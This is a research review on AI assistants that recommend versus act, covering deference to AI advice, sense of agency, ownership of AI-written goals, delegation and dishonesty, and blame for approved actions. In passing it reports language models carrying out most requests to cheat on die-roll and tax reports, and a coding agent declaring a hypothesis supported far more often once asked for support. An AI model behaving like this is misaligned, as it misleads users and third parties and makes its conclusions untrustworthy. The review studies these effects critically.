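The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan beforehand prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. The late registration hardly affects the main result, since no reasonable choice of analysis would turn 86% agreement into 50%, but it gives more reason for caution about the smaller effect on the final recommendation.

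The trial also had no human advisers. A confident colleague who argued for one option might have influenced the analysts just as much, and people don't usually say that someone who took a colleague's advice failed to decide. One difference is that millions of people may get advice from the same model, far more than a colleague advises.

The trial also had no group in which the agent decided alone, so it can't show whether recommending first led to better decisions than acting first. It does allow a rough comparison of influence. An agent that carried out its assigned options would have had an influence close to 100 points, so leaving the choices to the analysts reduced the agent's influence by perhaps 28 points. The analysts had about an hour, relevant training and the freedom to argue, far more than a traveller has when she taps "Yes" on a notification.

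The premise that people decide by accepting or declining a recommendation is therefore only partly true. They have the authority to refuse, and the analysts did reject the agent's option about one time in seven. But their influence depends on having a view that could lead them to refuse, and on being able to hold on to it. The traveller probably knows whether she would rather join by video. She is unlikely to have an opinion about how her assistant estimates delays, and would have to form one before her approval could change anything. This is one reason for an assistant to ask people what they think before it recommends an option.

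### Pilots and poor advice

Researchers studying aviation found similar effects long before language models, in tasks where some of the advice was plainly bad. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave each of 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a program for changing a flight's route. In one version, the pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, they could also set limits, such as how much turbulence to accept, and ask the computer for a route that met them. In the most automated version, the computer proposed a route without waiting for a request.

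All three versions left the final choice with the pilot. But when the computer's proposal was poor, pilots who received it automatically were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to work out a route themselves. The proposal had shaped how they looked at the problem, including which alternatives they explored. Pilots with the most automated version also had the sketching tools, so they could have investigated the problem just as the others did.

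Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two kinds of advice for pilots dealing with in-flight icing in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tail, and the two call for different, sometimes opposite, responses. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, the pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greater with the command display.

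Of the four functions a machine can take over, a status display stops at analysing information, while a command display also selects the action. A recommendation-first assistant resembles the command display. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to work out a response, which gives her a chance to notice that the report doesn't fit what the aircraft is doing. The experiment had only nine pilots in each group, and they had seconds to act, so it doesn't show how often a traveller with all evening to think would accept bad advice. Today's assistants are also right far more often than those aids, which makes bad advice rarer but no easier to recognise.

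Unlike the analysts' trial, the two experiments compare people who received a recommendation with people who had to form a judgement from information. In both, having the final say was less of a safeguard when the machine had already selected an answer.

### When many people consult the same model

An analyst who adopts an agent's preference gives the cooperative one defensible analysis instead of another. But a whole field may settle on one side of a question that the evidence leaves open if a thousand analysts adopt the same model's preference. IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of a false consensus and of AI safety reviews that are less independent than they look.

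To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose analysts working without an agent divide evenly between two options on each of four choices. Two analysts will make the same choice half the time and match on all four about 6% of the time. If everyone has an agent with the same preferences and follows it 86% of the time, two analysts will make the same choice about 76% of the time, since they match when both follow the agent or both depart from it. They will match on all four about 33% of the time.

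A board that received the same recommendation from both might treat the second as confirmation of the first, even though much of the agreement came from the model. The trial didn't test this directly, because the agents' preferences were set by coin flip and so differed between analysts. The calculation also assumes that an ordinary agent is as influential as one told to argue, and that analysts would otherwise be evenly divided. If most of them already favoured the same option, the agent would increase agreement less.

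Uniform choices are sometimes useful. Studies that measure productivity the same way are easier to compare, and if one option is better, it is good for everyone to choose it. But people who rely on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors no longer cancel out. Uniform advice can also fail because everyone follows it. If an airline cancels a full flight and 150 passengers ask the same assistant for another, it may recommend the same eight o'clock nonstop to all of them, and most will find it sold out.

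Some evidence also suggests that agents vary more than this worry assumes. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. They ran each agent 20 times with no person involved. Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. The agents' estimates mostly stayed close to the human ones.

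This weakens the claim that agents always converge on a single method, but it only partly answers the worry about recommendations. An agent can explore by trying 53 models and reporting them all, but when it advises an analyst it has to favour something. The same agent could vary widely when exploring and hardly at all when recommending, as the 91% of identical runs in the analysts' trial suggests. Alizadeh and colleagues also found some narrowing. When several survey questions were combined into one measure of support for social policy, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction, apparently because the agents built the measure in more uniform ways. The experiment can't show whether people who consult agents become more alike, because nobody worked alongside them.

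In a further test, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, because it left out the rule it would otherwise have used to turn estimates into a verdict. A user can thus strongly influence an agent's conclusion by telling it which answer she wants. If twenty analysts all asked for support, nearly all of them would get it, and their verdicts would agree even though their estimates were no closer than before.

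## Feeling in control and feeling that the result is one's own

Just over half of the analysts felt that their final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, although coin flips had decided much of the analysis behind it. Feeling that a result is one's own is poor evidence of having influenced it, but the feeling may still affect what people do with the result. The argument for recommending first also depends on this feeling, because one of its premises is that people feel less ownership of a result when an assistant acts unasked.

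Sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action, and psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own. A traveller who taps "Book" may feel that she caused the booking but still think of the itinerary as her assistant's. The two feelings tend to go together, though. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative AI tools, ratings of agency and ownership correlated at about 0.6, so either one would account for only about 36% of the variation in the other.

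Questionnaires sometimes measure ownership and responsibility together. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of people using AI to prepare for a negotiation, measured agency and ownership with separate sets of questions. The ownership questions covered whether the preparation felt like the participant's own work, whether it reflected their reasoning, and whether they felt responsible for its content. Someone could feel responsible for a document that didn't feel like theirs, so a single ownership score can hide a difference between those two feelings.

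### Measuring the feeling of control

The simplest way to measure sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, or how much they caused an outcome. This works for any task, but people answer after they know how things turned out. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research in which people reported more agency for actions with good outcomes than for actions with bad ones.

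The main alternative to asking people about control is to measure how long they think passed between their action and its effect. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter than it was when the action was their own, which psychologists call intentional binding. If something else moves the person's finger, such as a mechanical arm, the interval tends to seem longer than it was.

*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to measure binding. In the first, participants watch a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds. They press a button when they like, which causes a beep, and report where the hand was at the press or at the beep. In other trials, the press causes no beep, or the beep comes without a press. Total binding is how much later people place the press when it causes a beep than when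 it doesn't, plus how much earlier they place the beep when they caused it than when it came without a press.

In one of their experiments, the beep came 250 milliseconds after the action. When the 18 participants pressed a button, they judged the press to be 7 milliseconds later and the beep 36 milliseconds earlier, a total shift of 43 milliseconds. When they tapped their own arm instead, the total was 109 milliseconds. Both actions worked equally well, so how people give a command can alter this measure even when their actual control stays the same.

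In the second method, people estimate the interval in milliseconds and researchers compare the estimate with the true figure. This method is less robust and can't show which of the two events seemed to move, but it takes less time and suits tasks where people need to look at something other than a clock. Most of the experiments on automation use it.

### Why the two measures can disagree

A person's binding may be a poor predictor of how they would rate their own agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, had people trigger tones or listen to tones that a computer triggered. Binding did not correlate significantly with participants' ratings of agency or with another indirect measure, the tendency to perceive self-made sounds as weaker.

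One explanation is that the measures draw on different information. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* describes a theory in which the instinctive feeling of agency comes from signals about one's own movements and from what one senses afterwards, while the considered judgement comes from beliefs and the social setting. A traveller who taps "Yes" and receives a ticket an hour later might feel little instinctive agency but still judge that she caused the booking, because she knows what the button does.

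*Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* (Ma, Hommel and Chen, 2019) reports experimental support for this explanation. Participants controlled a virtual hand that followed their movements either always or never in the first period, and half the time in the second. With a short break between the periods, the earlier experience affected ratings and binding in the same direction. Without the break, its effect on ratings reversed but its effect on binding did not.

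Binding experiments use intervals of up to a few seconds, but an AI agent may work for minutes or overnight. Nobody can usefully estimate a delay that long to the millisecond, so studies of agents will mostly have to rely on ratings.

### What happens as machines take over more

The classic experiment on automation and sense of agency predates language models. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked the route, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it on the controls and engage it. The experiment had four arrangements:

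| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Participants estimated the time between the command and a message reporting whether it had worked. After nine trials at each level, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Both measures of agency fell with every step up in automation. The effect on time estimates appeared with delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds, but not 0.75 seconds.

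The step from the third level to the highest is the closest match to the difference between recommending first and acting first. At the third level, the aircraft didn't turn until the person pressed a button, and at the highest it turned without them. The match is imperfect, since participants had no obvious way to ask for a different heading. They also timed different things at the two levels, because at the highest they had no button press to start from and used a light and a sound instead. The ratings don't have this timing problem, and they fell too.

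Participants also felt less in control at the first step, when the computer chose the heading but they still set and engaged it themselves. If the same holds for a travel assistant, the traveller loses some feeling of control when it selects a flight for her, and asking her permission to book preserves only the rest.

Within each person, time estimates and ratings were closely related across the four levels, with an average correlation of −0.84. This doesn't contradict Dewey and Knoblich, who compared people with one another. Automation can weaken binding and lower ratings in nearly everyone, even if the people with the strongest binding don't give the highest ratings. Each correlation in the flight experiment was also calculated from only four points.

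Some help does not seem to reduce people's feeling of control. In a second experiment by Coyle and colleagues, 24 people used a mouse to hit one of two targets, with varying amounts of help from a program that pulled the pointer towards the nearer one. Hitting the target caused a beep, and participants estimated the delay between the two. They underestimated it by about 17 milliseconds with no help and 16 milliseconds with mild help, but overestimated it by 10 milliseconds with medium help and 5 milliseconds with strong help. Participants' comments suggested that they had noticed even the mild help.

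Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer may be able to assist up to a certain point without reducing the sense of agency. The overall difference between the four levels of assistance was only just statistically significant, so it is uncertain where any such point lies. Unlike in the flight simulator task, participants picked the target themselves and the computer helped them reach it. People may mind help carrying out a choice less than help making one.

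### Balloons and empty choices

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) looked at whether automation also changes behaviour. Participants inflated balloons on a screen, earning a little money with each pump but losing what they had earned on a balloon if it burst. In the first experiment, 55 students either made every pump themselves or started the balloon and let the computer pump until they stopped it. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with automation, so they took fewer risks when the computer pumped.

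In the second experiment, the computer did the pumping throughout, and Chen and Zhang varied how each balloon started. After each one, 43 students rated how far they had felt in control of the inflation, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| How the balloon starts | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person presses any key at any time | 5.12 |
| The person presses a key that the computer names, at any time | 4.58 |
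| The person presses the named key within two seconds, or the balloon starts anyway | 4.10 |
| The computer starts it | 3.77 |

People who could choose the key rated their control about half a point higher, although the choice made no difference to the balloon. In the third arrangement, pressing the key could only bring the start forward by up to two seconds, but ratings were a third of a point higher than when the computer started by itself. Feeling in control therefore depended partly on choices that had almost no effect. A designer could use this to make an approval prompt feel more meaningful than it is.

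Participants also stopped slightly earlier as automation increased, after 21.7 pumps in the second arrangement, 21.2 in the third and 20.5 in the last. Chen and Zhang conclude that automation made people more cautious by reducing their sense of agency. The timing of the ratings weakens this conclusion. Participants gave each one after the balloon was finished, so a long and profitable inflation might have made them feel more in control, rather than the feeling of control leading them to inflate for longer.

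A third experiment, with 51 students, varied how often the program warned that a balloon was about halfway to bursting. Ratings of control rose from 3.46 when a warning appeared for 20% of balloons to 3.91 when it appeared for 80%. More help therefore made people feel more in control when it gave them information and left the decision to them. An assistant that reliably warned the traveller about tight connections might have the same effect.

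### Giving instructions and setting rules

People who use an agent spend much of their time giving instructions. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, describes research in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. It also cites an experiment in which people felt more agency the more options they had. A traveller may therefore feel more in control when an assistant offers her three flights than when it asks her to approve one, though the experiment didn't involve an assistant.

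Didion and colleagues found that the instinctive feeling of agency fades as a chain of events gets longer. In their first study, 35 people pressed a key, which caused a beep. A computer then spoke a direction and a square moved that way. Participants underestimated the first interval, judged the second about correctly and overestimated the third. In the second study, a game, choosing the direction affected people's judgements of having caused the movement but not their time estimates. Didion and colleagues infer that instinct won't be enough to make people feel responsible for what a computer does on their instructions, so designers who want them to feel responsible should get them to reflect on it.

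Who starts an exchange may matter separately from who acts. An assistant that interrupts the traveller to suggest a flight has started the exchange but left the booking to her. If she tells it to "sort out my flight" and it books one, she started the exchange and it acted. In *Agency Over Time*, Sarraf and Iden (2026) plan a four-week experiment to test the effect of who starts the exchange. A writing assistant will make suggestions for a consulting task, either when the user asks or on its own initiative, and users will have either a lot of scope to direct it or a little. Sarraf and Iden expect users to feel more agency when they start the exchange themselves, but expect the difference to be smaller when users have more scope to direct the assistant. They have published the design but no results.

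Some evidence suggests that people can feel in control of a machine that acts by itself if they have set it up. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate their sense of agency on a five-point scale. They estimated that, compared with a robot the user steered remotely, agency was about 0.9 points lower for an autonomous robot the user had taught, 1.9 points lower for an autonomous robot the manufacturer had programmed, and 2.0 points lower for a robot that an outside professional steered.

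This suggests that acting first does not always remove the feeling of control. A traveller who has taught an assistant her preferences may feel more in control of it than of a human agent who rings her from the airline. However, the description of the taught robot also said that the user could take over at any time, which may explain some of its advantage. The participants also rated only descriptions of the robots and had not lived with them.

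### Where ownership comes from

Psychological ownership has a different explanation. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) draws on the standard account by Pierce and colleagues, which traces the feeling to control, intimate knowledge and invested effort.

A traveller who plans a holiday herself has all three. If an assistant plans it and she taps "Yes", she has a little control, but she doesn't know why it chose one hotel over another and has put in almost no effort. If the assistant books without asking, she loses even that little control. On this account, a recommendation protects ownership only slightly unless the person does more than approve it. Someone who spends an evening writing detailed rules for an assistant that acts alone might feel more ownership of the trip than someone who approves every booking.

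### Goals that a model wrote

Chi and colleagues tested how ownership changes when a model writes something personal. In early 2026, they recruited 470 adults in the United States who had not already made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, answering questions such as what its most significant moments had been. Chi and colleagues then randomly assigned participants either to write three goals of their own or to receive three that GPT-5.2 based on what they had written. People in the second group retyped the model's goals word for word, so that both groups did some typing.

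The goals were supposed to be "SMART", a common checklist that stands for specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. On a scale from 1 to 5, another AI model gave the AI-written goals an average of 4.69 and the self-written ones 3.70. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap. The participants' own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, mostly favoured the goals they had written themselves:

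| Participants' rating | Wrote their own goals | Received the model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving them | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 |

The ownership gap is 1.38 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Chi and colleagues had predicted that people would be at least as confident with the model's goals, because those goals were better structured, but people were less confident. The small difference in clarity was not statistically significant.

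Two weeks later, 332 people took a second survey, in similar proportions from each group. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete action towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between about 16 and 36 percentage points. People who had written their own goals also remembered them better, although the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

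The follow-up relied on self-reports, and people may have found it easier to count self-written goals as begun. Almost any walk is a step towards "getting fitter", but it may not seem like one towards running five kilometres by March. Some people may also have written down things they were already doing. Chi and colleagues asked those who had acted to describe what they did, but a loose goal would still be easier to count as begun than a strict one.

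The model also knew little about what people wanted. It had their account of the past year, given in answer to questions that deliberately avoided goals. A well-formed goal could do well on the checklist even if it didn't suit the person. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a model with access to someone's plans and values might have written goals that the person recognised as their own.

People with low general confidence in their abilities lost the most sense of ownership. This makes it harder to justify AI-written goals as a service to people who find goal-setting difficult. Chi and colleagues suggest helping such people put their goals into words instead of writing the goals for them.

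### Did losing ownership cause people to do less?

Chi and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether the difference in ownership explained the difference in action. The analysis divides the effect of writing one's own goals on later action into a part that goes through ownership and a part that doesn't. The first part is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the effect of writing one's own goals on ownership and *b* is the link between ownership and later action among people in the same group. The second part is called the direct effect.

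The effect on action through ownership was 0.41 and the direct effect was 0.84, both in log-odds, a standard scale for yes-or-no outcomes. Ownership therefore accounted for about a third of the total effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect through ownership ran from 0.02 to 0.81, so the true share could be very small or more than half.

Random assignment supports *a* and the claim that the model's authorship reduced reported action, because the two groups differed only by chance before one of them received the model's goals. It doesn't support *b* in the same way, because nobody assigned people to feel more or less ownership. Suppose a woman wrote about watching her sister run a marathon, and the model gave her the goal of running one. If she dislikes running, she will neither feel that the goal is hers nor act on it. Her dislike would explain both, and making her feel more ownership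 might not get her to run.

Chi and colleagues argue that the direction of cause is unambiguous because they measured ownership before anyone could act. This rules out the possibility that acting on the goals created the earlier feeling of ownership, but a third factor, such as fit, could still have affected both ownership and action.

The claim that ownership explains almost all of the loss of commitment and importance is weaker still. Participants answered the questions in one sitting, and some of the questions were very similar. One question about ownership was whether "these are *my* goals", and the question about importance was whether the goal reflected what the person truly wanted. Answers to such similar questions would be closely linked even if neither feeling caused the other.

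The experiment gives good evidence that having a model write people's goals makes them feel less ownership of those goals and report acting on them less. It is weaker evidence about recommendations, because participants couldn't change or refuse the model's goals, as they could have with an assistant that recommends before it acts.

### Texts, apps and everyday tasks

Research also finds that people feel less ownership of what they write with AI help. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people's sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower with generic AI suggestions than without help, and 0.85 points lower with coaching from an AI that had a persona. Personalising the help raised ownership by 0.43 points, which offset only part of either loss.

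The size of the loss varies a great deal. According to Chi and colleagues, earlier work by Draxler and colleagues on AI-ghostwritten postcards found a drop of about 0.21 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the drop for goals. The drop may have been larger for goals because people have to live with them, whereas a postcard is finished once it is sent. It may also have been larger because people could not edit the goals at all.

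People seem to feel more ownership of a result when they contribute more to it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier work in which people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts. It also cites a study in which people felt less ownership when the AI acted as the writer than when it acted as the editor. Both results fit the idea that feelings of ownership come from control and effort.

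*Vibe Interventions* found evidence against that idea. In this experiment, a model built apps to help 300 people walk more, eat better or use their phones less. Some people could request up to three revisions, and for some the model had access to answers they had given about their interests. The average ownership ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows for the four groups with AI-made apps:

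| | Could not revise the app | Could revise the app |
|---|---|---|
| Model did not use their interests | 2.88 | 2.80 |
| Model used their interests | 3.49 | 3.16 |

Being able to revise the app had no detectable effect on ownership, though people who could revise it tended to find the process more demanding. The group that supplied personal information and then did no further work on the app felt the most ownership. This suggests that people can feel something is theirs because they recognise themselves in it, even if they did little to shape it. The comparison was exploratory, and the difference personalisation made may not hold up in another study.

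The revisions were also a poor test of control. Each request made the model rebuild the whole app, which could remove parts the person liked. People who asked for more revisions reported less ownership, but they may have asked for more because the first version suited them badly. An editor that made only the requested changes might give a different result.

The survey by Wei and colleagues suggests why a little control sometimes has a large effect. Some respondents felt more ownership after rejecting bad suggestions, because doing so helped them work out what they wanted. Others disowned text that didn't sound like them, or work they couldn't understand well enough to judge. An assistant that always proposes something acceptable would give people fewer chances to disagree and discover their own view.

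The survey also shows that comparisons can mislead when people choose which tasks to hand over. People often didn't feel that routine emails and formatting were their own, but they had handed these over because they didn't care about them, so handing them over may not have caused the lack of ownership. That lack may not matter for such tasks, since someone like the traveller probably doesn't want a baggage form to express who she is.

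### Recommending and acting have not been compared directly

Experiments that vary who acts mostly measure the feeling of control, while those that vary who writes mostly measure the feeling of ownership. Few experiments fall into both groups.

| Study | What it varied | Main feeling measured |
|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Who acts: who chooses, sets and engages a heading | Agency |
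| Coyle and colleagues, second experiment | Who acts: how far a computer moves the pointer | Agency |
| Chen and Zhang, second experiment | Who acts: who starts the balloon, and how | Agency |
| Didion and colleagues | How specific the instruction is, while the computer always acts | Agency |
| Chi and colleagues | Who writes a set of goals | Ownership |
| *Who Owns the Text?* | Whether and how AI helps with writing | Ownership |
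| *Vibe Interventions* | What the model uses, and whether the person can revise | Ownership and agency |

No known experiment has randomly assigned the same assistant to recommend or to act and then measured ownership of the result, although one may exist. The closest is a writing study cited in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*. People felt more ownership when they put AI suggestions into their text by hand than when the system inserted them automatically. The AI produced the suggestions in both cases, so the difference was in who inserted them. Inserting text by hand takes effort and means reading at least some of it. A one-tap approval requires neither, so it might not increase ownership in the same way.

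It is therefore plausible, but largely untested, that people feel less ownership of a result when an assistant acts unasked. There is better evidence that they feel less in control, though most of it comes from small experiments with simple tasks. Neither body of research shows that having the user quickly approve the action would prevent much of either loss.

In a direct test, researchers could give one group of travellers an assistant that books a flight only after they approve it, and another group the same assistant with permission to book without asking. If the first group turned down flights they disliked, they would end up with flights that suited them better, and might feel more ownership for that reason alone. To separate the effect of approving a flight from the effect of getting a better one, researchers could add a third group, whose assistant books without asking but chooses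 flights that the first group accepted in matching situations.

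## Who answers for the decision

When an assistant's booking goes wrong, who is responsible depends on what "responsible" means. Feeling responsible is a state of mind, blame is a judgement by other people, and liability is a legal duty to pay, put something right or accept a penalty. Suppose a manager's predecessor gave the assistant standing permission to rebook staff, and it puts an employee on a $900 flight. The manager doesn't feel responsible, the finance department blames her, and the company is liable because it has to pay the airline. Her predecessor may feel guilty when he hears about it, although nobody blames him and he owes nothing. Asking for approval could change who feels responsible, who is blamed or who is liable without changing the other two.

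### Dice and dials

If handing a task to a machine makes people feel less responsible, they may ask it to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard test of cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

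Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it in one of three ways:

| Who reports | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enters each result | About 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picks one of three sets of example reports, which are accurate, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
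| A program with a general goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people, but they didn't, so there is no sign that people chose them in order to cheat.

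The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the three sets of examples. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, and when they relabelled the dial.

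### Room to deny

To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write an instruction to lie, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". Someone who turns a dial towards profit hasn't written anything false, so she can tell herself or others that she wanted a good result and the program chose how to get it. Köbis and colleagues call this plausible deniability. But her setting still determined how far the program inflated the total.

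The experiments don't show that people felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation. Honesty fell by about 20 points even with explicit rules, which the researchers had not predicted, so vague instructions can't explain the whole effect. Perhaps writing a rule in advance feels less like lying than entering a false number several times.

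People instruct today's assistants in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. What they asked of the machine did not differ significantly from what they asked of the human.

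Across this task and one about reporting income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% to 95%. All four are now out of date, and newer models may refuse more often. When a human assistant refuses to lie, the person who asked has to reconsider or tell the lie herself, and a compliant machine removes that obstacle.

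People also avoided responsibility by delegating to each other before they could delegate to AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people chose someone else to decide how much to give away, and tended to choose whoever gave least. But delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In the paper's own experiment, a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents.

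No machine in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues proposed a report and waited for approval, so they don't directly test an assistant that recommends. Asking for approval could make people more honest or less. Suppose the traveller tells her assistant to claim as much as it can from the airline, and it drafts a claim for a hotel room she never paid for. If it sends the claim without asking, she can say she never requested a false one. If it shows her the draft first, she has to approve a specific lie, much like the people who wrote explicit rules. But she may find it easier to approve a lie the assistant thought of, and if she taps "Yes" without reading, she can still deny knowing about it.

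Researchers could test this by having people set the dial and then asking some of them to approve the program's ten proposed reports, shown beside the real rolls. If those people corrected the false reports, asking for their approval would have made them more honest.

### The moral crumple zone

A person can also take the blame for an automated system's failure that she could hardly control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human operator nearest to the technology protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

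One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot, which relies on their readings, disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the crew never recovered control. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

Elish describes how other people's decisions contributed to those mistakes. Two of the three pilots had flown mainly in highly automated aircraft, where they did more monitoring than flying. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and was beginning to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

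The rules for certifying autopilots also made pilots easy to blame. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the system has officially worked correctly, and only the human can be at fault. The maker of an AI assistant could use an approval prompt in the same way, by pointing out that the user approved the action.

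Elish saw a similar pattern in 2018, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. A preliminary federal report later described how the software had misidentified the pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking whenever the car was driving autonomously.

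Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press attributed them to a computer error. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. She chose her cases to explain an idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. They also concern public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

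### Does approval protect people or move the blame?

Asking for approval protects a person only if she can use it to stop a mistake. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a prompt will stop 136 out of 1,000 and record the user's approval of the other 864. Without the prompt, all 1,000 would run, but nobody could say that the user had agreed to them. Here the prompt prevents some harm but also lets the maker blame the user for most of the rest.

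One way to judge whether an approver deserves blame is to ask whether a reasonably careful person with the same information, knowledge and time would have refused. Suppose a prompt clearly states that a flight lands at 2 p.m., and the traveller approves it although her meeting starts at 1 p.m. She deserves blame because she could easily have caught the mistake. But a billing clerk may have the authority to approve or refuse an access role without the expertise to understand it. Blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a decision she had no real control over.

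Responsibility is harder to assign when a user approves a dangerous request after fifty harmless ones. The user could have read it, and perhaps should have. But the assistant's designers decided how many requests to show and how different a dangerous one would look. If they knew that people stop reading after a while, they share responsibility for what users then miss.

Who gets blamed also affects how safe assistants become. If a company can answer every complaint with a record of the user's approval, it has less reason to reduce errors or write clearer prompts. Its users then have more reason to be careful, but they can't redesign the assistant.

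### Why someone still has to answer

The usual reply is that people need a named human to turn to. If software rejects someone's job application, she may want to know why, correct a mistake and ask for a new decision. If she is told only that the system decided, she has nobody to argue with. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society in a way that contributes to justice.

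This is a good reason to name someone, but it doesn't have to be whoever clicked "Approve". A junior recruiter who confirms 200 rejections an hour can offer the applicant little more than a name. To correct a mistake, the named person needs access to the reasons for the decision and the power to change it. An employer could name a senior manager who has both and can also stop using the software if it keeps making the same mistake. The recruiter would still answer for her own carelessness, but not for the design of the process.

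American aviation regulations make one person, the pilot in command, directly responsible for operating the aircraft and give that pilot the final authority. Elish objects that engineers and managers gained more control over flights while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

European law addresses part of this problem by giving rights to the people a decision affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The law's examples include automatic refusals of online credit applications and recruitment without human intervention.

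An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the details as trade secrets.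 It argued that the businesses using its scores made the actual decisions.

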